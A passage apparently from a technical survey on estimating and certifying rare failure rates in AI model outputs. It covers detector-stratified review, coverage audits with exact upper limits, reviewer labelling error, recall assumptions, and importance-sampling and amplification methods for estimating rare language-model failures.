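Now suppose the evaluator reviews 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs. Among the flagged outputs, the evaluator finds about 45 failures, each of which counts as two. In 99.5% of rounds, the evaluator finds no failures among the unflagged outputs, and the estimate is close to 90. In the other 0.5%, an unflagged failure with weight 1,998 raises the estimate to about 2,000 or more. Across rounds, the estimate averages 100, the true number of failures.

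The table compares this plan with three others. Typical errors are in failures per million outputs. The upper limits assume that the reviews find no unflagged failures, and that under the uniform plan they find no failures at all.

| Plan for 1,000 reviews | Typical error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 316 | 0.30% |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 142 | 0.61% |
| 83 flagged, 917 unflagged (Neyman allocation) | 109 | 0.35% |
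| All 1,000 flagged | 10 | 99.9% |

The equal split cuts the typical error by 55% but doubles the upper limit, because only 500 reviews cover the unflagged outputs. (For the two mixed plans, the limits assign 4.9 of the 5 percentage points of δ to the unflagged group and 0.1 to the flagged group.) Reviewing every flagged output gives the most accurate estimate, 90 failures, which is always 10 too low. But it provides no evidence about the unflagged outputs, so it can't rule out that all of them are failures.

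The typical errors in the table are small because the detector missed only 10 failures, but the evaluator doesn't know how many it missed. A certificate also has to hold for pools in which the detector missed thousands. If it had missed 5,000, a sample of 500 unflagged outputs would still contain none of them in 8% of rounds, and the estimate would again be close to 90.

The normal interval doesn't allow for this possibility. Under the equal split, the nominal 95% interval contains the true total in only about 78% of rounds. Its width usually comes entirely from the flagged group, because the unflagged reviews almost always show no variation.

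### Auditing what a filter excluded

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study the same problem for filters that select documents for lawyers or studies for a systematic review. They audit coverage by labeling a random sample of what the filter excluded and calculating an upper limit on the number of relevant items it missed. The limits are exact at every sample size. In the detector example, the relevant items are failures and the excluded items are unflagged outputs.

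Labels on flagged outputs alone provably can't give a useful upper limit on the number of failures, since every output with no chance of review could be a failure. There is also a proven minimum number of reviews of unflagged outputs that any valid audit needs, even if it chooses each review based on earlier labels. Let N_0 be the number of unflagged outputs, and suppose the audit should certify that fewer than m of them are failures.

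1. When the detector has missed nothing, the audit should issue this certificate with probability at least 1 − β. Let T be the average number of unflagged outputs it reviews in that case.
2. Turn m randomly chosen unflagged outputs into failures. The audit reviews at least one of them with probability at most mT/N_0.
3. If it reviews none of them, it sees the same labels as before and takes the same decision. It therefore issues a false certificate with probability at least 1 − β − mT/N_0.
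4. A valid audit does this with probability at most δ, so T is at least (1 − β − δ)N_0/m.

To certify that the million-output pool contains fewer than 100 missed failures, with β and δ both 0.05, any audit must review at least 8,991 unflagged outputs on average. Uniform sampling must review about 29,500, and none of those outputs can be a failure. If the certificate must hold for every possible arrangement of failures, a better sampling rule could therefore save at most about 70% of those reviews, however accurate its predictions are.

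Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the method to an example of 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000. If reviewers check 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences and find none relevant, the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences, with a 2.5% chance of error. Finding one relevant sentence raises this limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. If reviewers also check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, the selected group contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences, with a 2.5% chance of error. Combined with the limit of 853 missed sentences, this puts the filter's recall, the share of relevant sentences it selects, at 85.3% or higher with 95% confidence.

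A detector can help with certification when more outputs can be reviewed. Suppose the evaluator of the million outputs wants to certify that they contain at most 200 failures, twice the true number. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged outputs finds 90 failures, so the evaluator must show that the unflagged outputs contain at most 110. This requires reviewing about 26,600 unflagged outputs without finding a failure, which has a 76% chance of happening. A uniform sample of the same total size, about 27,600 reviews, can certify the target only if it contains at most one failure, and the chance of that is 23%. The detector helps because reviewing the flagged outputs separately removes most failures from the group being sampled, which makes a sample without failures more likely.

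Grouping outputs more finely can instead raise the limit on the failure rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the excluded items into groups, calculating a limit for each and combining the limits with a union bound. If an evaluator reviews 1,000 unflagged outputs and finds no failures, the limit is 0.30% with one group but 2.3% with five equal groups of 200 reviews each. Each group's limit has to allow for a cluster of failures that its own few reviews missed. If the reviews were allocated proportionally, the evaluator can avoid this by pooling them, since the 3/n limit remains valid for the pooled sample.

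An evaluator can also audit several detector thresholds without a union bound. Lower thresholds flag more outputs and miss fewer failures. The evaluator fixes the thresholds and the acceptable number of misses in advance, tests the thresholds from lowest to highest, and stops at the first one that fails its test. The evaluator can choose an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one passes its test, so each test can use the full δ.

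*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI compilers and runtimes, includes an audit of this kind on real data. Two people reviewed 600 records that an initial filter had excluded and found four relevant ones. The filter kept 264 relevant records, and the study estimates that it missed about 45, which implies a recall of about 85%. If the 600 records were a uniform sample, the 95% upper limit would be about 102 missed records, and the audit would certify a recall of only 72%.

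### Reviewer mistakes at low failure rates

The zero-failure limit assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise at least a share s of failures, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that dividing the limit by s keeps it valid for independent draws. With s = 0.8, the 0.30% limit becomes 0.37%. Good outputs wrongly marked as failures can only raise the limit, so they don't invalidate it.

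Labelling errors can make the estimate far too high, though. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when 0.1% of items violate a policy and the labeller mistakes 0.1% of the rest for violations, about half of the measured violations are false. In the million-output pool, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false failures, compared with 100 true ones. Under the equal split, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 reviews of unflagged outputs gives a false failure, and each false failure adds 1,998 to the estimate.

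### Assumptions that tighten the limit

The most useful extra assumption is a minimum recall for the detector. If the detector catches at least 80% of the failures in this pool, and a review of all flagged outputs finds 90, the pool contains at most 112 failures (90/0.8 = 112.5). This lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.011%, and reviewers don't need to check any unflagged outputs.

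*SCARCE* (2026) uses a version of this correction. It divides the rate of flagged failures by the detector's recall on previously labelled examples. The result is exact only if recall is the same in the new population, and a detector can easily do worse on new kinds of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined model judges that check customer transactions handled by AI agents. On one batch, the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23, which no correction based on the judge's flags could have recovered.

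Measuring recall in the pool itself brings back the original problem, because it requires a sample of all failures, including those the detector missed. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that estimating recall with a typical error of w takes about R(1 − R)/(w²θ) labels on uniformly sampled outputs, where R is the recall and θ is the share of failures in the pool. For the million-output pool, a typical error of five percentage points would take 360,000 labels.

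Adaptive importance sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. One method sorts items into 256 bins by the classifier's score and arranges the bins in a tree, so that each label also informs predictions for nearby bins. After each batch of labels, it updates the predictions and the draw probabilities. It was tested on seven pools, with up to 3,381 negatives for every positive, by estimating the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are actually positive. After 2,000 labels, its squared error was the lowest or tied for lowest on six of the seven pools. On a pool of 53,753 product pairs, uniform and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured informative items.

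The method's guarantees are only asymptotic, so they don't bound what a classifier may have missed after 2,000 labels. The lower bound from the coverage audits also applies to adaptive sampling.

Proving that some outputs can't fail is safer than assuming a value for recall. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail at most once in a billion runs. Testing alone requires about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all inputs except a share w, testing requires only w times as many runs, all drawn from the remaining inputs. In the million-output pool, if a formal check proves 900,000 unflagged outputs correct and 1,000 reviews of the other 99,000 find no failures, the upper limit on failures among the unflagged outputs drops to 0.03% of the pool. Such proofs may be available for code but not for clinical summaries.

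### Making the model fail more often

All the plans so far choose among existing outputs, so they can only find failures that are already in the pool. An evaluator who can run the model may instead generate new outputs in a way that makes failures more common, then correct the estimate for the change. The evaluator is then estimating the probability that the model fails on a given prompt or set of prompts under its normal random sampling.

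The usual correction is again to give each output y an importance weight of p(y)/q(y), where p(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the original and altered models. The weighted estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

A non-negative, unbiased estimate of the failure rate gives a lower limit on the true rate but no upper limit. By Markov's inequality, the estimate is 20 or more times the true rate at most 5% of the time, so the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Unbiasedness doesn't similarly limit how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, because the estimate may be close to zero in nearly every run and very large in a few.

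*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged but copies some partial responses and drops others during generation. The method starts many responses with equal weights, pauses them at fixed points and groups similar ones. It then copies and drops responses within each group, keeping the group's total weight the same. For example, if a group with weight 0.001 contains a single promising response, the method can continue 100 copies of it, each with weight 0.00001. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

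This estimate is exactly unbiased for any grouping, but its error distribution is known only in the limit of many responses. In a test with a small story-writing model, toxic stories had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the estimate averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than ordinary sampling. The reference probability is uncertain because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million.

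Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They weight each output y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ in GPT-2 Small, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is counted. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The estimates are unbiased, but they can be far too low if the copy rarely produces some forms of the event.

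*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) extrapolates failure rates from a model that fails often to one that rarely does. The method starts with a base model and a version fine-tuned to avoid a failure.

1. Reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities, and continue past the base model. A number α measures the position: −1 is the fine-tuned model, 0 the base model, and higher values usually fail more often.
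2. Use unlabelled outputs to find a value of α at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line.
3. Label 1,024 outputs there. Their failure rate gives one point on the line, and the token probabilities of the failed outputs give its slope.
4. Follow the line back to α = 0 and α = −1.

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at α = 4.5. If the failure rate fell by a factor of five with each step of α, extending the line to the fine-tuned model would give an estimated rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. A slope 10% too shallow would make this estimate 2.4 times as high.

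Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured by direct sampling, which were as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. The estimates are extrapolated along a line that is not guaranteed to stay straight. As a check, ALE also calculates an unbiased estimate by weighting the same failures. The table gives both estimates, divided by the directly measured rate, for five of the harder coding tests. Coverage is the share of failures from direct sampling whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

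| Measured failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

Weighting worked well when coverage was high, but an evaluator can't check coverage without the direct measurements that the method is supposed to replace. In the first row, the unbiased estimate was about 80 times too low.

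*BEAVER* (2025) calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate from the model's probabilities instead of sampling. It explores possible responses and adds up the probability of those that satisfy a given constraint. The model's chance of violating the constraint is at most the remaining probability. To certify a failure rate below one in 100,000, the search has to find acceptable responses that account for more than 99.999% of the probability, and an automatic check must be able to judge each one.
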